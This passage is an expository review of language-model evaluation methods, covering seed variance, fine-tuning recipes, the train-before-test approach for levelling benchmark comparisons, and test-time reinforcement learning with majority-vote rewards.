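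In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent several weeks comparing training data and recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek. They then retrained one configuration, a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters, changing only the random seed.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Replies without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
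| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range between runs was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. In the worst run, the model also failed to use the requested answer format in 41% of replies. The same training can therefore produce a much larger format problem in one run than in another.

The spread between runs determines how many runs a tester needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level of significance, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the approximation

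n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where n is the number of runs for each model or recipe, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the size of the difference. Their three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs on each side. Confirming a two-point lead like B's would take about 100.

Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even if the true value were 2.3, detecting a two-point lead would require about 28 runs of each model. Repeating the training averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't remove bias from the data or the recipe.

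Chance may also explain some apparent benefits of better data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected 15,607 training examples whose reasoning showed signs such as backtracking and checking. A model trained on these scored 69.5, and one trained on the same number of random examples from the same pool scored 69.0. Given the variation between runs, this 0.5-point difference rules out a large benefit from the selection but not a modest one. It doesn't conflict with the much larger spread in the MATH500 experiment, because that experiment compared separate datasets rather than selections from a single pool.

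How much the random seed affects accuracy after fine-tuning depends on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and found that none was consistently best. The variance in accuracy was 18.22 on RTE, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the variance was 0.07, a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The paper suggests that some tasks are more stable because they have larger datasets or simpler distinctions.

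Measures of behaviour vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters five times on the same data, and its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. All the fine-tuned models were more harmful than the originals, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

### The training recipe

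Some variation between seeds comes from a poor recipe. In *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, Mosbach describes fine-tuning BERT with 25 seeds under three recipes. One was the original BERT recipe, and another used Mixout, an earlier method for making training more stable. The third started with very small updates, increased them gradually but kept them small throughout, and trained for longer on small datasets. The table shows the results on RTE.

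| Recipe | Average accuracy | Best run | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT recipe | 50.9% | 67.5% | 4.5 |
| Mixout | 65.3% | 74.4% | 7.9 |
| Small, gradually increasing updates | 67.3% | 71.1% | 2.7 |

RTE has two possible answers, so an average of 50.9% is about what guessing would give. A tester using the original recipe could easily have concluded that BERT had no relevant ability, even though a different recipe raised the average by more than 16 points with the same model and data.

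Mosbach traces the failures to the training process. In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers almost vanished early on, and the model never learned even its training examples. The number of updates mattered more than the number of examples, although other researchers had blamed small datasets. When Mosbach reduced the size of a dataset but trained for more passes, the spread between runs returned to its level with the full dataset.

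Researchers sometimes restart training several times and keep the best run, and this can change which recipe looks better. On RTE, for example, Mixout had the best single run, but the recipe with small, gradual updates had the best average. A model given more restarts than its competitor also has more chances of a lucky score.

### Full fine-tuning can distort what a model has learned

The choice of which parameters to train affects how well a model handles unfamiliar items. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared training the whole network with freezing the main network and training only a new output head, using ten image datasets.

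| Parameters trained | Images like the training data | Images unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Output head only | 83% | 66% |
| Whole network | 85% | 59% |

For example, suppose the pretrained network represents every input by multiplying it by 1, the output head multiplies the result by 1 again, and the correct answer is always twice the input. The network needs separate weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but both use the same output head.

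Training only the head changes its weight from 1 to 2, which gives the right answer for every input. Training all the weights in small steps changes the head's weight and the network's weight for familiar inputs together, until each is about 1.41. Their product is about 2, so familiar inputs get the right answer. But the training examples don't change the network's weight for unfamiliar inputs, which stays at 1, so the model multiplies those inputs by about 1.41 instead of 2.

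Full fine-tuning made the pretrained representations less consistent with each other, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. They found that training the output head first and then the whole network helps, because the rest of the network needs to change less when the head is already good. This raised accuracy on the unfamiliar images by 10 points compared with full fine-tuning from the start. Full fine-tuning could still do better when the pretrained representations were poor or the test images were very similar to the training images.

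Some tests, such as the oLMpics size probe, use different kinds of items from those used in fine-tuning. Feature distortion makes low scores on these tests harder to interpret, because it does the most harm when test items differ from training items. A low score on new objects could also mean that fine-tuning damaged what the model knew about them. Talmor and colleagues avoided this risk on most of their probes by freezing the main network.

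The evidence from images may apply less strongly to language models. The experiments gave each network a new, untrained output head, while a language model can often keep the head it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning then starts closer to the safer second stage, in which the head already works.

### Whether the gain tracks ability

If fine-tuning mainly uncovers hidden ability, a model that learned more in pretraining should score higher after fine-tuning, even if it scored no higher before. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, tested this by fine-tuning checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B, which are copies saved at many points during pretraining, and comparing their scores before and after.

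On MNLI, scores before fine-tuning stayed flat throughout pretraining, even with solved examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, so the extra pretraining had evidently helped in a way that the scores before fine-tuning didn't show. Fine-tuning helped little or not at all on tasks the model had already learned in pretraining.

The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of ability. A gain of zero could mean that the model was already showing everything it could do, or that it had no relevant ability and learned nothing from the data. On MNLI, the scores after fine-tuning are more informative than the gain, but they don't show whether the later checkpoints already understood the task better or only learned it faster.

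Sun and Dredze used the same number of passes through the data for every checkpoint, and they acknowledge that checkpoints may learn at different speeds. They also did not vary the training seed, so they could not measure how much of the difference was due to chance.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which more pretraining led to worse results after fine-tuning. The paper compares OLMo-1B checkpoints trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoint was better on every task tested. After instruction tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC.

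A badly chosen update size doesn't easily explain the reversal, because the researchers chose it separately for each checkpoint. They also averaged three runs. However, the public checkpoints came from different points in a schedule that gradually reduces update size, so the researchers also trained small models from scratch and completed the schedule for each one.

They then added random noise to the small models' parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. At first, the benefits of pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but eventually the damage grew faster than the model improved. Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. Smaller updates reduced the damage but could also prevent a model from learning the new task well.

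The MNLI result and this reversal can both be true of OLMo-1B, because more pretraining can make a task easier to learn while making other abilities easier to damage. The decline appeared only after about 2.5 trillion tokens, and it did not appear in tests of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. Longer pretraining can therefore worsen fine-tuned scores in some models, but this is not a general rule.

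Fine-tuning before a test can therefore reverse a correct ranking as well as fix a misleading one. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned scores of the two OLMo checkpoints would have thought that the earlier one had learned more.

### When fine-tuning lowers the score

Fine-tuning can make a model look worse than it was, although critics usually worry that it makes the model look better. In *EVE*, Raj and Deb (2026) compared Adam, a standard method for updating parameters, with a new method called EvE by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the training split of GSM8K. They scored the model on all 1,319 test questions in two ways.

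Strict scoring accepted only a number written after "####", the format used in GSM8K's own solutions. Lenient scoring used that number if there was one, a boxed answer if there wasn't, and the last number in the reply if there was neither.

| Model | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 27.9% | 73.5% |
| Adam, shortest training | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Adam, medium training | 58.2% | 58.2% |
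| Adam, longest training | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| EvE, shortest training | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| EvE, medium training | 53.7% | 53.7% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at writing answers in GSM8K's form but worse at getting the right number. The original model often solved the problem but didn't write the answer in that form, so fine-tuning seems to have doubled its accuracy under strict scoring. Under lenient scoring, the original model beat every fine-tuned version by at least 14 points.

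Raj and Deb chose the update size by how well the model predicted the words of the reference solutions, not by how many problems it solved. They suggest that a model can get better at this prediction by imitating how the solutions are written, without getting better at arithmetic. Alternatively, training on GSM8K's solutions may have replaced a better way of working through problems that the model already had.

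The paper calls the original a "base model", but it is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. A true base model would have had more to gain from the same training. Each row comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a loss of at least 14 points in every row. The result shows that this recipe harmed this model, but fine-tuning on GSM8K might not be harmful with a different recipe or model.

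Fine-tuning on one dataset can hurt performance on others that test the same skill. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned OLMo-1B on one paraphrase dataset, its scores on other paraphrase datasets fell. But fine-tuning it on MNLI raised its scores on other tests of inference.

Fine-tuning sometimes lowers scores by introducing a new format problem. In the Greek experiments, the original Qwen model scored 92.9% on mathematics, and a version that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had fine-tuned scored 83.3%. The fine-tuned model left out the requested answer line in 18.2% of its replies, compared with 3.3% for the original. Among replies that included the line, the original scored 96.0% and the fine-tuned model 95.8%.

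This comparison may make the fine-tuned model look better than it is, because the questions on which it followed the format may have been easier. But another check also suggests that some apparent losses were not real. All 12 fine-tuned versions that the researchers examined did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by about 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the fine-tuned versions scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

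## Giving every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them

Earlier training also affects scores when testers use each model as its developers released it. Developers have already trained some models on tasks like those in the test and others hardly at all, and testers didn't choose that training and usually can't inspect it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose correcting for this with more training of the same kind. If every model gets enough practice with a task, the head start some models had should no longer matter.

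### Head starts that direct evaluation leaves in place

By 2024, developers were training models on the test task in several ways. Some, including the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7, added instruction data to pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of pretraining text and compared the resulting benchmark scores, which may have adapted their models to the benchmarks even if nobody deliberately added benchmark-style questions.

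These practices give models different amounts of task familiarity, which is how well earlier training has prepared a model for a task's format and conventions. Testers can seldom measure task familiarity, because most developers don't publish their training data and it isn't clear which practices count toward it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. The comparison explains the proposal well, but it leaves out the main objection. Fine-tuning on 100,000 practice questions might teach a model some of what the test is supposed to measure, whereas a month at altitude doesn't teach anyone to run.

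### The advantage of newer models

The main experiment used the same 56 base models, divided at November 2023, and the same fitted curve as the format experiment described earlier. Written out, the curve is:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

- A is a model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- c is the point on the log-compute scale at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing.
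- α is how steeply accuracy rises after that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average advantage of newer models at the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing.
- ε is whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

Suppose that a test has four options, so r is 0.25, and that accuracy starts to rise at 10²² operations and gains 0.15 for each tenfold increase in compute. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should score 0.25 + 0.15, or 40%. If θ is 0.07, a newer model trained with the same compute should score 47%.

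The estimated θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, which means that newer models led by about 7 and 19 percentage points.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, training every parameter for three passes through the data. For MMLU they used the roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 examples from two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. Afterward, the gap between newer and older models was only 0.005, or half a point, on each benchmark, and on MMLU it slightly favoured the older models. Newer models had changed comparatively little, while older models had gained far more, with double-digit improvements for some that had been guessing.

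The fine-tuning recipe might have favoured the older models. It initially lowered the scores of several newer ones, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers gave those models smaller updates. To check for bias, they picked the best of five update sizes for each newer model on MMLU and kept the older models' settings unchanged. The gap moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, so the choice of update size doesn't explain the result.

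A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. In a second analysis with a more flexible curve, the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K was 0.000 with a standard error of 0.032. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6 points behind to 6 points ahead, and a true lead of 6 points would be a third of the original lead. The MMLU estimate is more precise, and its interval runs from about 2 points behind to 1 point ahead.

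Comparing models at equal pretraining compute can also hide progress. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and used a similar amount of pretraining compute, so neither is better by the measure in the equation. But Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters, so running and fine-tuning it takes much less compute.

### Creating the advantage and removing it

If newer models lead because of task training, giving older models that training should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this using only older models. They kept one copy of each as a control and fine-tuned another copy of the larger ones for one pass through the same task data. Then they fine-tuned both groups further and compared them again.

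| Comparison | MMLU gap (points) | GSM8K gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuned older models against untouched copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

One pass of fine-tuning created an advantage slightly larger than the one that newer models had, and further training of both groups removed it.

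The researchers also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 examples, it was right about 52% of the time on either benchmark, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are good evidence that task training could account for the whole advantage, and that giving every model the same fine-tuning can remove such an advantage. A tester also needs to know whether the fine-tuning would preserve an advantage that comes from something else, such as better history books in a model's pretraining text. One could test this by training half the models on extra history books, fine-tuning all the models on the same multiple-choice questions, and seeing whether the first half still did better in history. The researchers did not run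 this kind of experiment.

But in their results, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, and the fitted equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94% before. Wang and Heckel, who prepared models with a form of reinforcement learning, found that most reasoning models lost nearly all of their lead over the base models they came from. But the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

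The procedure greatly changes comparisons between individual models. On MMLU, the average model moved 4.8 places in the ranking, and one moved 16. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2, and every model in the Pythia family scored about as well as guessing. Afterward, all three families improved with compute along very similar curves. The researchers also measured how far the best accuracy at each level of compute had risen since November 2023. After they fine-tuned all the models, this rise was about a sixth as large as before on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K.

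The evidence is against the claim that Qwen's developers had found a much better way to turn compute into knowledge. A Pythia model that scores at chance on MMLU is still less useful for answering such questions than a Qwen model that scores above chance.

### Where the levelling is incomplete

Giving every model the same fine-tuning adds the same amount of practice with the test format, but models that began with more practice still have more in total. The method can only remove that advantage if practice eventually stops helping. Suppose one model has already seen a million multiple-choice questions and another has seen none. After both are fine-tuned on 100,000, the first has still seen a million more than the second, so the comparison is fair only if 100,000 questions are enough to learn everything useful about the format.

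Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that older models' success in catching up supports it. This is reasonable, because if the older models had needed more practice, they should still have trailed, unless some other advantage made up for it.

The assumption held less well on five other benchmarks. The researchers reused the models they had already fine-tuned, without choosing new data to suit these tests.

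| Benchmark | What it tests | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The remaining gaps on MATH Level 5 and MMLU Pro were statistically significant, possibly because the practice data was a poor match for those tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four, so models had little practice in answering with letters after D. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the gap was 4.9 points before fine-tuning and 1.6 after it, which was no longer significant. Even matching the number of options therefore seems to affect how much of the gap disappears.

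Newer models may also have a real advantage on these two benchmarks. If a gap remains after fine-tuning, a tester can't tell whether it reflects ability or unsuitable practice data. A tester who keeps changing the data until the gap disappears would be assuming that the newer models have no real advantage.

The results for GPQA and MuSR help to separate the effect of task training from that of leaked test items. The makers of the leaderboard that includes these benchmarks considered both unlikely to have leaked, because GPQA restricts access to its questions and MuSR was new. Newer models still scored higher on both, but giving every model the same fine-tuning on other questions removed their lead.

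Giving every model the same fine-tuning does not solve the problem of leaked test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. If one model has memorized the answers to a test, fine-tuning on other questions will not give the other models those answers, and it may not make the first model forget them. Equal fine-tuning can therefore make a comparison look fair when it isn't, unless the tester also checks for leaked items.

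Instruction-tuned models gave similar results to base models. Among 36 of them, the same fine-tuning cut the newer models' lead from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, and accuracy rises sharply only above a certain amount of compute. Researchers call this emergence. A developer who tests only small models therefore gets no warning of what larger ones will do.

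Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the threshold depends on how much a model has been trained on the task. They tested the older models on MMLU at several points while fine-tuning them on multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how much of the variation in accuracy a linear fit to log compute explains.

| Practice questions | Compute at which accuracy starts to rise | Variation explained by a straight line |
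|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, the compute threshold fell by a factor of 23, from near the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to near that of the 410-million-parameter one.

This could be because the small models had some of the knowledge all along but couldn't match it to a letter, or because they learned to answer from the practice questions. For multiple-choice tests, independent evidence supports the first explanation. ARC and HellaSwag showed no sudden rise under cloze scoring but did when the researchers rewrote them with lettered options, and cloze scoring also gave a smoother curve on MMLU. None of these results required fine-tuning, so the sudden rise seems to come largely from the lettered format.

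The sharp rise on MMLU remained under the Brier score, which measures how close a model's probabilities are to the right answer. This counts against other researchers' explanation that the rise comes from using accuracy, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

The explanation is less clear for GSM8K, where models write out a solution instead of choosing a letter. After fine-tuning on 320,000 examples, the threshold fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹. That much mathematics could well have taught small models methods they didn't have. Fine-tuning also makes this ability easier to predict from small models, but the prediction is for fine-tuned models.

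### Rankings from 24 benchmarks

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extends the method to many more tests and examines whether it makes their model rankings agree. Without the shared fine-tuning, a model can rank near the top on one test and near the bottom on a similar one, which makes it hard to choose between models.

They tested 61 base and instruction-tuned models from six families on 24 benchmarks of language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training split, making five passes through the data. They tried three update sizes for each model and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. To save memory, they used LoRA, which adds a small number of new parameters and trains only those.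 This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, which they tested without solved examples in the prompt.

To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

For example, if one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the two benchmarks agree on the order of two pairs (A and B, A and C) and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

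The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it, which halved the number of disagreements. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

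Tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when the researchers counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, so chance differences between close models don't explain the improvement. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised tau from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

They also looked for a common factor behind the scores by applying principal component analysis to a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted combination of columns that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. It would account for 100% if rescaling a model's score on one benchmark gave its exact scores on all the others. It accounted for 70% under direct evaluation and 86% after fine-tuning. Among the Qwen models, it rose from 74% to 93%.

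Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes confounding differences in how much benchmark-related data each model had seen. Wang and Heckel partly replicate this with a different method of preparing models. Model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed before this preparation and became much more consistent afterward. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after. Wang and Heckel's comparison covers far fewer benchmarks than Zhang and colleagues' does, all in mathematics.

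### Agreement about what?

Fine-tuning can make benchmarks agree on how models rank by removing either an unfair head start or a real speciality. Suppose one model is better at medicine and another at mathematics, and direct evaluation correctly ranks them in opposite orders on the two subjects. If training on 50,000 medical questions brings the second model up to the first in medicine, while the first gains less from practice in mathematics, the two benchmarks will now agree, but they will no longer show that the released models had different strengths. Tau rises in both cases, so the increase doesn't show which kind of difference fine-tuning removed.

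The first component also increases with pretraining compute, so compute is an obvious candidate for its cause. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Zhang and colleagues checked how well the rankings agreed among models of similar size.

| Parameters (billions) | Tau, direct evaluation | Tau, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
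| Less than 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All sizes | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement in every group, but much of the high overall agreement comes from comparing large models with small ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a tau of 0.28 after fine-tuning means that two benchmarks rank 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with about 60% before fine-tuning and 50% for random rankings.

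The results for separate families fit this explanation. Tau rose from 0.25 to 0.88 for the Pythia models, which differ greatly in size, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the Yi models, which used very similar amounts of compute.

Some drop within each group is expected, because similar models are harder to rank on any test. It is also useful to know that direct evaluation can hide even the effect of size, as it did for Pythia. But someone choosing a model usually has a size in mind and needs to know which of several similar models is best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra work of fine-tuning is acceptable because its rankings carry over from one benchmark to others, so a tester needs fewer benchmarks. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, however, the ranking on one benchmark would be a poor guide to the rankings on the rest.

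### Predicting the ranking before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may create the shared ranking instead of revealing it, if some models respond better to this recipe whatever the benchmark. To test this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a measurement made before fine-tuning that predicts the ranking after it. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). They measured it on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts from 2025. Every model was older than that, so none could have seen the text in pretraining.

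For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings afterward. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.51. (The researchers left out the Gemma models, because their software measured perplexity unreliably for them.)

The figure for base models makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone produced the shared ranking, since perplexity could be measured before fine-tuning began. But it doesn't show that the models already had the abilities the benchmarks test. A model that predicts text well may also learn quickly during fine-tuning, which would produce the same correlation.

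The figure for instruction-tuned models is plausibly lower because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity becomes a poor measure of what the model learned in pretraining. The 0.51 therefore isn't strong evidence against the method, but the best argument for the method also doesn't cover the kind of model that most people use.

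Model size also complicates the correlation of 0.78, which includes base models of all sizes, because larger models usually have both lower perplexity and better scores after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, kept size constant by making 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. They varied the training text and the training objective, such as predicting the next word or filling in missing passages. They then fine-tuned every version and checked whether perplexity could predict which version in each pair would do better.

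| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with retrieved text | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity when filling in missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Solved examples in the prompt, same type of task | 57% | 77% | 47% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model with the better ordinary perplexity usually did worse after fine-tuning.

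The varied training objectives probably account for part of this. A model trained to fill in missing passages may be worse at next-word prediction but still adapt well to new tasks. All 61 models in the train-before-test study were trained on next-word prediction, so both results can be correct. But the high correlation in that study may not hold among models of the same size.

The last row of the table supports train-before-test. In two of the three cases, a model's performance when prompted with solved examples of a task poorly predicted its performance after fine-tuning. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model therefore has reason to compare candidates after fine-tuning.

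*How2Everything* (2026) tests models on writing instructions for practical tasks. The researchers gave checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B the same fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. Later checkpoints gained substantially more from the reinforcement learning. The researchers argue that if the gains came mainly from learning a format, earlier checkpoints should have gained about as much. This is evidence that the fine-tuned score depends on what pretraining has provided. However, earlier checkpoints might also be slower to learn a format, and later ones might be better at learning the task without already being able to do it.

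More pretraining doesn't always help a model learn, as the OLMo-1B checkpoints in the previous section showed. Springer and colleagues also found this in small models they trained from scratch. When they fine-tuned every model with the same large update size, the models with the most pretraining could end up worse even at the fine-tuning task, although they had been better at predicting text beforehand. Choosing the update size separately for each model, as Zhang and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, but then the models don't get exactly the same fine-tuning.

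### The models and benchmarks left out

The choice of benchmarks may have affected the agreement. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 that had at least 1,000 training examples and removed 13. They dropped seven because they require long answers, which are slow to test and too hard for the smallest models. They dropped another five because more than a fifth of the models did not improve after fine-tuning. Leaving out these five probably raised the agreement after fine-tuning, since many small models would probably have stayed close to guessing on them and their order would have been partly random.

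The last one, a paraphrase test called PAWS, correlated negatively with 23 of the other 24 benchmarks under direct evaluation. The researchers blamed an unusual prompt. Removing a benchmark because it disagrees with the others would normally be a serious flaw in a study of agreement, but removing PAWS made direct evaluation look better, so it may have reduced the reported benefit of fine-tuning.

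When a model did not improve, the researchers used its score from before fine-tuning. They say this was rare and happened mostly with models of fewer than 500 million parameters. Using the earlier score protects those models from a recipe that harms them, but it also hides some cases in which fine-tuning would have made a model look worse.

The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and none was newer than 2024. The earlier study tested models from 2021 to mid-2024, with up to 70 billion parameters. It is unknown whether recent flagship models would show the same pattern, and testing them is difficult because some companies do not easily allow customers to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that in such cases "the problem is with the model provider." That may be a good reason to ask for access, but a tester who can't get it still needs another method.

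Many newer benchmarks also lack training data, so the researchers recommend that future ones include it. Computing time is another obstacle. In the study of 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, while testing took about 400.

### Potential instead of prior ability

Zhang and colleagues measure what they call potential, the performance a model reaches after a given amount of fine-tuning. They do not claim that this shows what the model could do when it was released, and they present it as a complement to direct evaluation. Direct evaluation remains the better guide for someone who will use a model without changing it. Potential is more useful for choosing a base model to adapt, or for deciding during pretraining which checkpoint to develop further.

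Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, says that the question becomes "who learns this best, given the same starting point?" The models actually start from very different points and get the same fine-tuning data, but this is clearly a different question from the one in oLMpics. The oLMpics researchers wanted to know what a model had already learned, and used fine-tuning to remove an obstacle to measuring it. In train-before-test, the test partly measures how well a model learns from the fine-tuning data.

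When every model gets the same fine-tuning, one may score higher because it learns some biology from the practice questions or because it learns faster than the others. Neither is a valid objection to the comparison, because the higher score still correctly measures the model's potential.

A score after fine-tuning still depends on the data and the recipe, so it shows a model's potential with that data and recipe, not its potential in general. Shortcuts also remain a problem. A model that is good at finding accidental patterns in training data could rank highly on all 24 benchmarks, and the benchmarks would then agree partly because they all measure that skill.

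The makeup of the common factor is also unsettled. Zhang writes that it correlates strongly with scale and compute, but data quality, architecture and training methods probably contribute too. The smaller components that appear in direct evaluation may come from exposure to particular benchmarks, though he describes this as an open question. If some of them instead reflect real specialities, a ranking by potential will give a user less information about what each model is good at.

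In the earlier biology test example, model A scored higher before fine-tuning and model B scored higher after it. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on similar questions should probably prefer B, if repeated runs confirm its small lead. A company that wants to use a model immediately on questions in that format should prefer A. Neither ranking shows which model learned more biology in pretraining.

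## Training on the test questions without their answers

Train-before-test needs suitable practice data for each benchmark, and many benchmarks come with none. AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers use as a test, has only 30 questions a year and no official training split. MIMIC-CDM tests models on clinical cases, and anyone who wanted practice cases would have to pay doctors to supply the diagnoses.

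Wang and Heckel avoid this problem by training each model on the test questions without showing it the answers. They use reinforcement learning and need correct answers to only one or a few examples.

### One labelled example, then a vote

In the first stage, the model is trained on a single question with a known answer. At each of about 100 steps, it writes 32 responses, and a program rewards those with the correct final answer. This can teach the model to finish its reasoning and put the answer where the scoring program checks for it, though one question can't teach it much mathematics. For the clinical cases, Wang and Heckel used four labelled examples, one for each possible diagnosis.

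The second stage uses a method that Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each test question 32 times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Researchers call this the majority answer, even when fewer than half of the responses give it. Responses with the majority answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Wang and Heckel ran this stage for 300 steps, with four questions in each step.

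Suppose a question reads "A shirt costs 20 dollars after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The correct answer is 25. A tempting mistake is to add 20% to the sale price, which gives 24. The table shows three sets of eight answers a model might give and, for each set, how many of the eight rewards would be the same if the program had the correct answer.

| Sampled answers | Majority answer | Correct rewards |
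|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 24, 24, 16 | 25 | 8 of 8 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 25, 25, 25 | 24 | 0 of 8 |
| 24, 24, 25, 16, 30, 4, 40, 22 | 24 | 5 of 8 |

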